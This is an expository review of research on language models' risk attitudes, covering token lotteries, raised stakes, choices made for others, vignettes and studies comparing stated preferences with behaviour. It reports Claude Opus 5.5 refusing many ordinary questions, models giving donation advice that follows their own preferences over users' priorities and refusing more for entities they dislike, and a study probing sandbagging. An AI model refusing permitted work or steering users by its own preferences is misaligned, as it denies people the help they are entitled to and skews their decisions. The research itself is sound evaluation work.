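For the main test of stability, the researchers used the ladder of 5 to 15 tokens and four models: Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6, from xAI. They varied the answer format, the order of the options, and whether the model saw all the rungs together or one at a time. They also rewrote the prompt in dozens of styles, including legal prose, a drill sergeant's orders and film noir. Other versions added one sentence to the original prompt, saying, for example, that a poker group would see the answer or that the Atlantic Ocean widens by a few centimetres a year.

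The table shows how much the certainty equivalent varied, in tokens. The first row is a standard deviation, and each of the others is the largest difference between versions.

| What changed | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same prompt repeated) | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Style or layout of the prompt | 0.86 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| One added sentence | 0.91 | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
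| Order of the options | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rungs together or one at a time | 1.46 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 |

Mikaelson and colleagues write in one sentence that Opus 5 is "substantially more stable" than the other models, but their figures show the opposite. The measures are spreads, so a larger number means less stability. Opus 5's answers differed by almost 15% of the gamble's expected value depending on whether it saw the rungs together or one at a time.

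The rows for style and for added sentences cover only the 80% of versions that varied least. A zero there means that four-fifths of the rewordings made no difference, but a buyer would also want to know about the rest. Some of the added sentences also change the content of the choice, such as those stating that tokens convert into computing credits for the model or that this round matters a great deal. A model with a steady attitude to risk might reasonably respond to those, so part of Opus 5's 0.91 may not be instability. Opus 5 also failed the test of changing the order of the options, which is cleaner because reordering leaves the content of the choice the same.

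The researchers also tested OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes. Newer and larger models were mostly steadier and closer to risk-neutral. Among the full-size models, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, where 9.5 is risk-neutral on this ladder. The trend was less regular among the smaller models. One version of GPT-5.4 was at 7.06, more cautious than its predecessor from the GPT-4 generation.

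### Raising the stakes

A fund might try a model on a few thousand dollars before trusting it with the full portfolio. To test whether such a trial would show how a model handles larger sums, Mikaelson and colleagues raised the average payoff of a gamble from $10 to $10 million while keeping the outcomes 50% above and below the average. The table shows the approximate share of expected value that each model gave up to avoid the risk, and the CRRA coefficient this share implies.

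| Model | Premium at $10 | Premium at $10 million | Implied CRRA coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% | 0.7 to 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% | 0.4 to 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% | 0 to 0.6 |

The models' premiums change with the stakes, which rules out constant relative risk aversion, so no single coefficient describes any of these models. Sonnet 5 moved from "very risk averse" to "stay in bed" on Holt and Laury's scale. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly changed when the researchers reworded the token gamble, but it was inconsistent across stakes and gave up about $800,000 of expected value on the largest gamble.

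Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to be more careful with large sums from human data or safety training. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious only when the larger payoffs were real. The models became more cautious even though the dollars in their prompts were hypothetical, so they resemble people playing for real money more than people answering hypothetical questions. This could be because the models learned the published conclusion that people are careful with large sums, but the experiment doesn't test that.

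In the stakes experiment, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed within 4% of risk-neutral at every stake, but both were more cautious on the anchor's bare dollar gambles. Llama's anchor results imply a premium of about 15% for a gamble of the same shape around $200. Qwen took the sure amount at every rung when the gamble had the widest spread, so the researchers could not calculate a baseline for it. The stakes prompt printed the gamble's expected value and asked the model to accept or reject the sure amount, while the anchor prompt offered options A and B. The printed expected value may be why two cautious models looked neutral. A supplier could describe Llama as risk-neutral or as risk-averse about dollars, depending on the prompt.

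### Choosing for someone else

The next experiment used tokens again and compared each model's choices for itself with its choices for a human or another AI system. When choosing for others, the model relied on its estimate of what the recipient would prefer. Five of the nine models chose differently depending on the recipient. The table shows their certainty equivalents for a gamble worth 10 tokens on average.

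| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |

All five were most cautious for the human. The other four models were between 9.46 and 9.64 for every recipient. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret this as a strong commitment to maximising expected value. The result also suggests that these models did the estimation badly, because most people in experiments give up some expected value to avoid a risk. If a pension fund's members would accept 7.5 certain tokens, Kimi K3 would be close to their preferences and GPT-5.6 Sol would be two tokens away.

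When Opus 5 chose for a human, its valuation of the gamble shifted by about 1.1 tokens. Its answers changed more, by 1.46 tokens, when the researchers showed it the rungs together instead of separately. The comparison between recipients is still fair, because the format stayed the same. But the value Opus 5 gave this gamble on a person's behalf, 7.98 tokens, depends on the format the researchers chose.

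The researchers then told the models that the tokens would have consequences. For a human, each token was worth $10. For the model itself or another AI, more tokens meant more GPU cores (the processors that run AI systems) or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. Of the nine models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol responded to these stakes in at least one version. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a statistically reliable change, and 18 of those were towards caution.

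Most of these changes were small. Only seven of the 18 exceeded half a token, and four of them came from Opus 5. Qwen3-8B is one of the eight because of a change of a tenth of a token. The largest reliable change, 1.18 tokens, occurred when Opus 5 chose for another AI and the tokens controlled steering.

Where the researchers could separate the effects of GPU cores and steering, steering produced more caution. This is hard to call an attitude to risk, because the prompt gave no exchange rate between tokens and steering. The model may have assumed that a moderate amount was enough, just as a hospital with ten patients has no use for an eleventh dose. The researchers tested whether describing consequences changes the answer, and in most models it does, slightly. They did not try to convince the models that the consequences were real.

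The effects of the two kinds of change were roughly additive. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious by 0.39 tokens when it chose for a human and by a further 0.67 when the tokens were worth money, and both changes together made a difference of 1.06. The researchers found this pattern only within the token game, but if it held elsewhere, a tester could measure each factor separately and predict their combined effect.

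### Adding a realistic scenario

For the last step, Mikaelson and colleagues wrote 13 vignettes. In six of them, the model plays a human official who chooses, for example, between two crop varieties in a drought or two ways of building a subway extension. In the other seven, it plays an AI system choosing between risks to its own computing power, energy, user ratings or independence. Each vignette offers a sure option and a gamble in the same form as in the token game.

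The scenarios had little or no effect on several models. Sonnet 5 stayed at its baseline in all 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro departed from theirs only in the pension investment scenario. These models treated years of life and tonnes of grain much as they treated tokens. This makes them predictable, but it would also make them poor advisers in any setting where the last unit of a good is worth less than the first.

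Opus 5, by contrast, stayed within 0.04 of its baseline (about 0.8 tokens) in all eight token conditions, sometimes above and sometimes below. But nine of the 13 vignettes made it more cautious, and none made it less cautious. A tester who saw only its token choices would not have predicted this shift.

The largest shift, 0.44, came in a scenario about oversight. One framework lets the model make a guaranteed number of decisions in every 100 without human review, and the other gives an even chance of 80 or 10. From Opus 5's baseline, that shift puts its switching point almost at the gamble's worst outcome. In one published reply, it chose 14 guaranteed decisions over the gamble, which averages 45, and explained that it did not value independent decision-making for its own sake. When offered 34 guaranteed decisions, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average of 45 and took the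 gamble.

Opus 5's choices fit a rule against gambling with human oversight better than a preference for less independence, which can't fully explain them. A model with that preference would choose the gamble over 75 guaranteed decisions, and the researchers discarded results with that reversed pattern. In a similar scenario about the number of users it reaches, Opus 5's shift of 0.31 implies that it would accept roughly 8 million guaranteed users in place of a gamble averaging 26 million. Neither result is much evidence of how it would handle risk with a person's pension.

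Measured by raw premium, Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse, with a premium above 20%, in six of the 13 scenarios instead of nine. This is partly because the scenarios differ in spread. In one about school test scores, the gamble averages 70 points and the worst outcome is 58, so even a model that refused every gamble would have a premium of only 17%.

The summary score for domain sensitivity is harder to defend. Mikaelson and colleagues calculate it from how often a model switches between risk-averse and risk-seeking. No model switched, so all nine score zero, including Opus 5, whose caution varied most across scenarios. A hospital that saw that zero in a supplier's document might wrongly conclude that the model behaves the same way everywhere.

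### What counts as neutral in a scenario

In the pension scenario, the model manages the retirement savings of public school teachers. One fund offers a guaranteed return, and the other has an even chance of returning 12% or 2% a year for a decade. The benchmark treats a guaranteed 7% as neutral because it is the average of 12% and 2%, but this ignores compounding. Over ten years, a dollar grows to $3.11 at 12% and to $1.22 at 2%. The average is $2.16, which is what a guaranteed 8% a year would produce.

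A model that switches at 7% has a CRRA coefficient of 0.9 for money, which is already "very risk averse" on Holt and Laury's scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted a guaranteed 5% in one published reply, which implies a coefficient of at least 2.8.

Two published replies from Opus 5 show how much a model's decision can depend on which calculation it uses. The guaranteed return was 5% in both cases. In one reply, the model took the guaranteed return, arguing that a coefficient of about 5 would justify the choice. In the other, it took the gamble because it calculated that the gamble would be worth about 5.9% a year even with a coefficient of 10. The first claim is correct for the money the fund holds after ten years. The second applies the coefficient to a single year's return. Over the whole decade, a chooser with a coefficient of 10 would value the gamble at only about 2.8% a year. In the second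 reply, the model also noted that a real manager would usually do better to blend the two funds, which the prompt did not allow.

A different problem with the medical scenario is that a model may reject the riskier drug because of the inequality between patients instead of the risk. The model recommends a treatment for everyone with a neurological disease. One drug gives patients 8.5 extra years on average, and the other gives half of them 15 years and the other half 2. Each patient who takes the second drug faces a gamble, but a health authority that treats thousands of patients can be almost certain of an average of 8.5 years.

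The anchor can't correct for such differences or for the size of the stakes. It adjusts for the numbers in the prompt, which in the pension scenario are percentages averaging 7, but the savings of a state's teachers are worth far more than $7. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash both became more cautious as sums grew, so the apparent effect of the scenario could partly come from the large stakes. Sonnet 5 doesn't fit this explanation, because it reacted most strongly to large sums but stayed at its baseline here.

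The vignettes are also artificial in many of the same ways as a lottery. The odds are still even, so rare disasters never appear. The model is usually told that nobody can predict which outcome will occur, so it has no reason to investigate. It only writes an answer, which has no consequences.

### When the model doesn't answer

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model than Opus 5, but could not profile it because it refused too many questions. It refused every time when the tokens were its own, 69% of the time when they belonged to a human and had no stated value, and less often for another AI. It refused 70% of the questions in the AI scenarios and 33% in the human ones. Even on gambles with no story, it refused up to 33% of the time in some cases.

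The order of the options had a large effect. In the oversight scenario, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the sure option first. The decision was the same in both versions, so the refusals can't reflect an attitude towards the risk. The researchers suspect a reaction to the wording, yet their introduction describes the same refusals as "more extreme risk aversion", which their evidence doesn't support.

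The refusals may have come from safety classifiers, which are programs that screen requests, rather than from the model itself. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, these classifiers can decline a request to Opus 5.5, and the reply then carries a refusal code and usually a policy category. One category covers prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning in a fixed section of the answer. The prompt that Mikaelson and colleagues used for the stakes experiment does this, and some of their published replies to the pension scenario contain such a section. The researchers report that the filter gave no reason for its refusals, and they did not test this explanation.

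Even if a classifier did object to the reasoning section, that wouldn't fully explain the refusals, because the classifier would have no obvious reason to object more when the gamble came first. Opus 5 also has safety classifiers, but it refused none of its 17,750 questions. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that a model's own refusals can carry the same code as a classifier's, so the code alone doesn't show whether a classifier or the model declined the question.

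Dropping the refusals doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model refuses 69% of the questions at one rung and takes the sure amount in 80% of the rest. If it had answered every question, its share of sure choices could have been anywhere from 25% to 94%. The certainty equivalent depends on where that share crosses 50%, so the answered questions alone don't determine it.

Missing answers are also rarely a random sample. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that the share of missing answers varied between models and between experimental conditions. For *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of social bias, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues collected 720 answers from three small models, of which 154 were refusals. All the refusals came from one model, which refused questions about North Koreans about twice as often as questions about Americans. The usual practice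 of removing refusals hid this difference. Including the refusals did not help, because the scoring tools that could tell biased from unbiased answers mostly rated a polite refusal as unbiased. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the scores of the answered questions.

The same remedy would work for a risk profile, which would report a refusal rate for each stake, recipient and scenario. Testers shouldn't count a refusal as a safe choice. If a hospital's model refuses to rank two treatments, the hospital's default determines what happens next, and that default may be the more dangerous option.

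Forcing an answer creates a different distortion. The ladder allows only A or B, so a model that is undecided over a range of sure amounts may appear to have a precise switching point. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of how question formats affect models' stated preferences, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" as well as pick a side. The models gave these neutral answers to 48% to 100% of the questions, depending on the model.

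### Why newer models look steadier

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier because they increasingly calculate expected value and act on the result. The calculation gives the same answer whether a scenario is written as legal prose or film noir. If so, the models' stability comes from a procedure rather than anything like a person's temperament.

The token ladder offers some experimental support. Older OpenAI models came closer to risk-neutral when they were given all the rungs together and when they were prompted to write out their reasoning. Both changes make the calculation easier, and the newest models depended less on them.

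The researchers then examined the reasons models gave for their choices. They paired an older and a newer model from each of seven families and collected 13,538 replies in which a model chose the option with the lower expected value, along with a sample of replies in which it chose the higher. Two models from other developers classified the replies without being shown which model had written them. The researchers used only categories on which the two models' labels agreed well, and a third model settled most of the remaining disagreements.

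The older models could do the arithmetic. Five of the seven stated an expected value in at least 93% of the replies that went against it, and calculation errors explained few such choices in any family. More often, several older models gave the scenario more weight than the numbers. Newer models tended to ignore the scenario, and among replies that followed expected value, the share that never discussed it rose in all seven families. In OpenAI's family, that share rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6.

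The choices changed in the same direction. Scenarios shifted the older models' choices in 65 of 131 usable conditions and the newer models' choices in 43 of 141. Sonnet 4's choices shifted in 11 conditions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, while their successors' choices shifted in at most one condition each. GLM was an exception, because the newer model went against expected value more often than the older one.

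This is good evidence that many newer models respond less to context in these tests, but weaker evidence of why, because a model's written reasons may not be what produced its choice. The steadiness under rewording and the coded reasons also come from largely separate experiments, so the link between them is an inference. GPT-5.6 Sol, the clearest case of a model that calculates, still became more cautious at $10 million although the prompt printed the expected value, so it evidently does not apply the expected-value rule everywhere.

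Other results suggest that models can also be stable without calculating expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues wrote some scenarios in which a low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. Models refused to risk triggering it, and rewording moved their position by only 0.01 to 0.06. In scenarios where models were also cautious but the low outcome was just less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved their position by 0.15 to 0.24. The researchers tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt makes it clear which rule applies, whether or not that rule is to maximise expected value.

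On that account, a stable score on the token ladder shows that a model has settled on a rule for token ladders. An agent at work may have to find the options and estimate the odds itself, and it isn't told which rule applies. Mikaelson and colleagues have not yet compared their profiles with how agents behave in such work. They plan to test whether the profiles predict violations of safety rules and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to earn a high score.

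## Experiments that compare elicited preferences with behaviour in other tasks

Several groups of researchers have tested whether models' choices or statements in one setting predict their behaviour in another. Some of these experiments measure how models respond to risk. Others measure preferences about countries, policies or the environment, and bear on risk only by analogy. The most direct test would measure a model's choices between lotteries and then the risks it takes as an agent with software tools, but none of these experiments does this.

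### Perceived risk and the decision that follows

The strongest evidence for stable profiles comes from *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, which used three simulated jobs instead of lotteries. Six models and 100 people did all three:

- Drone navigation: fly a drone across a grid with walls and a hidden wind, then rate how dangerous the environment was.
- Clinical triage: watch a simulated patient's vital signs change over up to 12 steps, rate the danger to the patient, and assign an urgency level from 1 (immediate) to 5 (non-urgent).
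- Investment: look at 60 recent price changes for three assets, rate the risk in the market, and divide a portfolio among the assets.

The ratings, all on a scale from 0 to 100, separate how much risk a model perceives from how it responds to that risk. Suppose two models see the same patient, and one assigns level 2 while the other assigns level 4. If the first rated the danger at 80 and the second at 30, they disagree about the patient's condition. If both rated it at 60, they disagree about how much danger calls for urgent care, and only this disagreement reflects their attitudes to risk. The ratings are needed because case notes and price charts, unlike lotteries, don't state the odds.

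The researchers sorted every decision into one of five categories, from 1 (most cautious) to 5 (boldest). For each model and task, they then fitted a curve, E(x), that gives the expected category at each danger rating x, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They took two numbers from the fit. Risk attitude bias is the average height of the curve,

bias = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx,

which lies between 1 and 5, with lower values for more cautious models. Risk sensitivity is the slope parameter of the fit, which measures how quickly decisions become more cautious as the rating rises.

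Two models can have the same bias but differ on the other number. A model that assigned level 3 to every patient would have a bias of 3. So would a model whose levels fell steadily from 5 for the patients it rated safest to 1 for those it rated most in danger. A hospital could use only the second model, because the first doesn't distinguish between patients.

A bias of 3 also doesn't mean that a model is risk-neutral, because the index only places the model relative to the other participants. For the drone and investment tasks, the researchers set the boundaries between categories by grouping all participants' decisions together, so a portfolio's category depends on what everyone else chose. The index can't show how much expected value a model would give up for safety.

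Most of the models responded consistently when they repeated a task. The researchers ran each model 30 times in each of three fixed conditions per task. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave similar danger ratings, its decisions fell into the same category 99.7% of the time. Grok 4 was the least consistent, at 80% overall and 66% in triage. Qwen3-Max made consistent decisions, but its ratings of the same drone flight conditions varied widely.

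### What five models in the same order can prove

To test whether attitudes carry over between tasks, the researchers ranked the six models by bias in each task, from most cautious (1) to boldest (6).

| Rank | Drone navigation | Clinical triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Grok 4 | Grok 4 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
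| 4 | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
| 5 | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-Max | Qwen3-Max |
| 6 | Grok 4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 |

The rankings for triage and investment are identical. The drone ranking differs only in the position of Grok 4, which took the most risk in the drone task and the least in the other two. This reverses the order of five of the 15 pairs of models. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reverse order, is therefore (10 − 5)/15, or 0.33, between the drone task and each of the others.

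That agreement is very unlikely to be luck. Three random orderings of five models would be identical once in 14,400 tries. Even if we could drop any one of the six models to make the orderings match, the chance would be below 1 in 2,000.

Dropping Grok 4 matters because a buyer who has tested a model on only one task can't tell whether it will behave like Grok 4 or like the other five. One exception in six is compatible with a true rate of exceptions anywhere from below 1% to above 60%, and the six were prominent models from six developers, not a random sample. The other five show that a shared order across unlike tasks is possible, but not how often it occurs, so they don't establish the researchers' broader claim that a profile from one domain "retains predictive value in others".

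The shared order may also come from how the models use the rating scale, rather than from their attitudes to risk. Suppose two models treat every patient identically, but one consistently gives higher ratings, such as 80 where the other gives 60. At any given rating, the patients rated by that model are safer, so it assigns them a less urgent level and appears bolder. If it gives higher ratings in all three tasks, it will appear bolder in all three. Comparing the models' decisions on identical cases, without using the ratings, would help to rule this out.

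The drone task has further problems. The model rates the danger after the flight, when it can see how often it hit a wall, so its own decisions influence its rating. The scoring also treats moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind, but in the published prompt the wind pushes the drone forwards or backwards along its route. Moving up or down doesn't correct for that and may just be a detour around a wall. Grok 4's reversal occurred in this task, so it could reflect how Grok 4 finds a route more than how it handles danger.

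The models' ranking on the risk sensitivity index changed from task to task, and the researchers conclude that risk sensitivity depends on the task as well as the model. Even if a hospital knew that a model was generally cautious, it would not know how much more cautious the model becomes as a patient's condition worsens.

Results from poker are similar. In simulated games of no-limit Texas Hold'em, frontier models ranged from conservative to aggressive, judged by how often they entered a hand and how readily they raised before the shared cards appeared. Most kept their style when their opponents changed. But their usual style did not determine how they responded when the game became riskier or they ran short of resources. Some cut back on everything, some cut back selectively and others hardly changed.

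The models in the three simulated jobs also covered a much narrower range of attitudes to risk than the 100 people did. A patient who wants an unusually bold or cautious adviser might therefore not find one among these models, even if their ranking from cautious to bold is reliable.

### What a missed diagnosis costs

A probability has a fixed meaning, unlike a danger rating from 0 to 100. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a patient was to have a given condition. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. They used the probabilities and decisions to work out how bad each kind of error must be for a model's decisions to make sense.

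If p is the probability of the condition, the expected cost of each action is

- diagnose: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- rule out: p × cost of a missed case
- defer: the cost of deferring.

Suppose a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. If the model can't defer, it should diagnose the condition whenever its probability is above 20%, compared with 50% if the two errors were equally bad. If the model can defer, and deferring is half as bad as a false alarm, it should rule the condition out below 12.5%, diagnose it above 50% and defer in between.

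These cost ratios measure how a model weighs one kind of error against another. They are not risk-aversion coefficients, but they are closer to what a hospital needs to know than a certainty equivalent in tokens. Only the ratios matter, because doubling all the costs leaves the best decision unchanged.

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (at two levels of reasoning effort) on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants. They also asked each model to state the costs it would use. The table shows how many of each model's decisions were the best available, given its probabilities and each of three sets of costs.

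| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with a probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The stated costs described the models' decisions poorly. Asking for them again with a particular patient's details in the prompt made little difference on average. The fitted costs had an advantage because the researchers estimated them from the same decisions they were used to explain. But that advantage doesn't account for a match rate of 24%, since picking one of the three actions at random would match about a third of the decisions. If a hospital asked GPT-5 in its minimal setting how it weighs missed cases, the answer would be inconsistent with the model's diagnoses.

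The last column is the most relevant to lotteries. For these decisions, Yamin and colleagues added to the prompt the probability that the same model had given for the same patient in a separate conversation. This added no new information about the patient, yet the model's decisions changed. Without the probability, models had deferred almost every time in some conditions, as if deferring had almost no downside. They decided more often when it was included, which implies that they treated deferring as worse than before.

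If stating a probability changes how a model weighs errors, then the risk attitude it shows in a lottery may not apply to decisions about a patient whose chart contains no probabilities, even when the model estimates the chances correctly. Measuring the model's beliefs therefore doesn't solve this problem.

Yamin and colleagues tested how serious the problem was by predicting how much models would benefit from being given the true probability for each case. When they assumed that the model's costs would stay the same, their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, so models tended to improve less where the predicted benefit was larger. When they used the costs implied by the model's decisions after it received the probabilities, the correlation rose to 0.75. This second method can help explain the improvement afterwards but can't forecast it, because it relies on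 decisions the model hasn't yet made when a forecast is needed.

Telling a model how to weigh the errors worked better. The weighting implied by its decisions then usually moved in the right direction, though often too little or too far. GPT-5's weighting moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. A hospital could thus influence a model's attitude by describing its own, but it would have to check the model's decisions to see whether the model had adopted it.

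### Principles and particular cases

A supplier might skip the fitting and ask a model which principle it follows. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared answers to general yes-or-no questions with choices between two options in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions, six of them about risk, and worded each in ten ways. For risk, the competing principles are maximising expected value and avoiding risk.

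Their simplest measure is the gap between how often a model endorses a principle and how often it follows it. If a model endorses risk neutrality in nine out of ten wordings but makes the risk-neutral choice in only four out of ten scenarios, the gap is 0.5. Across the six risk questions, the gap averaged 0.47 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1 on one question, so its general answers always favored one principle and its choices always followed the other.

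These large gaps are hard to interpret because the general and specific questions aren't always about the same thing. In a published example about dating, the general question is whether people put looks before money. In the specific question, the model plays "Peter" and chooses between two women. A model could answer that most people put looks first and still have Peter choose the higher earner, without contradicting itself.

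Some scenarios also change the trade-off. A model that would sacrifice one life to save five may reasonably hesitate to sacrifice two. Gu and colleagues count such changes as deviations from the stated principle, although a yes-or-no answer can't specify a limit. At least one of the published risk figures is wrong as well, because one measure of a gap for Gemini gives a difference of 31 percentage points and another measure of the same gap gives none.

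Gu and colleagues call the specific choices revealed preferences, the economists' term for preferences inferred from what people do. But each choice is still a single letter typed in reply to a question, and the model loses nothing by picking one letter over another. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a stated principle fails to predict answers to other questions than that it fails to predict conduct. Both models are also several generations old.

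### Preferences that don't affect the work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, went beyond multiple choice and examined the work that models produce. Their experiment concerns preferences among outcomes rather than attitudes to risk. The outcomes include saving the lives of people of a particular nationality or religion, saving animals of a particular species, and enacting a policy.

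They asked seven models to choose between pairs of such outcomes and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. By the standards of a lottery study, these models had clear and coherent preferences.

The researchers then had each model write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translate from Chinese to English. They told the model that it was in a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces without seeing the promises.

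If the preferences worked as incentives, the pieces written for a favoured outcome should have won more often. Across 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2% of the time excluding ties, which is within the margin of error of 50%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit.

A result like this might only mean that the judges couldn't tell good work from bad, or that the models were already writing as well as they could. Zhou and Ackerman tested these explanations by changing other parts of the prompt.

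| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Favoured outcome against disfavoured outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently do better when the prompt asked them to, and the judges detected the improvement. For example, asking for effort made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer and their proposed remedies more concrete. The researchers found no feature of the writing that differed reliably between the favoured and disfavoured outcomes.

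The last row shows that a promised consequence can affect the work. Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The researchers chose these outcomes because developers probably train models to avoid them, and did not use the models' own rankings. The effect may therefore come from a trained reluctance to help with harm rather than a general tendency to work harder for better outcomes.

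Whatever the reason, knowing a model's preferences with 94% accuracy did not help predict how well it would write. The missing effect may show good training rather than empty preferences, because developers train models to do equally good work for every client, as a conscientious translator does regardless of what she thinks of their causes.

Preferences did predict behaviour in some of the UK AI Security Institute's tests. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also studied preferences that don't involve risk. The researchers wanted to know whether a model might sandbag, meaning deliberately underperform, when a task served something it disliked. A model can do this strategically only if its preferences influence its behaviour. The researchers measured five frontier models' preferences among various entities with two independent methods,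 which gave highly consistent results. They then observed the models' behaviour without telling them to act on any preference.

Slama and colleagues found that all five models they tested gave donation advice that matched the models' own preferences, even to simulated users with different priorities. All five also refused requests more often when the requests were about entities they liked less. On a question-answering test, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, by less than one percentage point, while one model showed the opposite pattern and two showed no pattern. On complex agentic tasks, the study found no evidence that preferences affected performance.

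The positive result matters because a pension fund would be buying advice from a model. Attitudes to risk may not behave like preferences among entities, but if they do, a model that dislikes gambles might recommend safer funds even to clients who want risk. The same dislike might not make the model check a company's accounts more carefully before investing, though an agent's exposure to risk can depend as much on such checks as on which of two bets it prefers.

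### From choice lists to games

Games allow a more exact comparison, because researchers can fit the same utility function to a model's answers and to its moves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) applies this method to preferences about money, fairness and the environment. The researchers gave 15 instruments to three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B). Some instruments are price lists like Holt and Laury's, but they trade money against environmental benefits instead of safety against risk.

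The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner. In one, the players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. In another, they must jointly reach a target or risk losing the money they kept. In the last, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. The researchers described the value of every outcome with one formula, given here in simplified form:

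U = m × [(1 − a)X + aY] − q × |X − Y| + e × E,

where X is the player's own money, Y is the partner's and E is the effect on the environment. The weights m, q and e show how much the player cares about money, inequality and the environment, and a is the share of the concern for money that goes to the partner.

In the instruments, all three models gave the partner's money about as much weight as their own (a of about 0.5), but in every game they gave it almost none (a close to zero). A player with an a of 0.5 would give up 4 tokens so that the partner could gain 6, while a player with an a of zero would not give up any. The models also gave the environment much less weight in the games.

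Different weights can lead to the same moves, so Abels and colleagues used the weights from the instruments to predict the outcomes of the games. They looked only at the last round, where players have no later rounds to plan for, so poor planning can't explain a wrong prediction. Every model earned more for itself in every game than predicted.

One possible reason is that the models treated the game partners differently from the recipients in the instruments. The game prompts disclosed the partner's rule, such as copying the model's last move, and a model may be less generous to a script. If so, the instruments and the games measured generosity towards different kinds of recipient.

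Predictions from one game to another were better. For this test, the researchers gave the models 23 personas with stated priorities. A function fitted to a model's moves in one game usually predicted its moves in another at least as accurately as assuming that the model followed its persona perfectly. The weights from different games also agreed with one another more closely than with the weights from the instruments, especially for money and the environment.

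The personas show that a good score on the instruments can be misleading. When the prompt told a model to care only about the environment, which should make e equal to 1, the instruments gave an average of 0.95. Two of the games gave 0.88 and 0.99, but the game with the shared stock gave 0.42. Part of this drop may be measurement error, because taking less from the stock can protect both the environment and the player's own earnings, so the moves don't show which of the two the player wanted.

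None of these weights measures risk attitude, although the game with the joint target does involve a gamble. Suppose the target is 10 tokens, the partner gives 5, and missing the target brings a 50% chance of losing everything. A player with 10 tokens can give 5 and keep 5 for certain, or give nothing and have an even chance of keeping all 10 or losing them. A risk-neutral player who cares only about money is indifferent, and a risk-averse one gives 5.

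The formula uses only the average value of a gamble, so it can't represent risk aversion. If a player contributed to be safe, this would show up in the fit as something else, such as concern for the partner or the environment. All three models did appear to care more about the environment in this game than in the game with the shared stock, and some of that apparent concern might be caution.

### Why profiles transfer in some experiments and not in others

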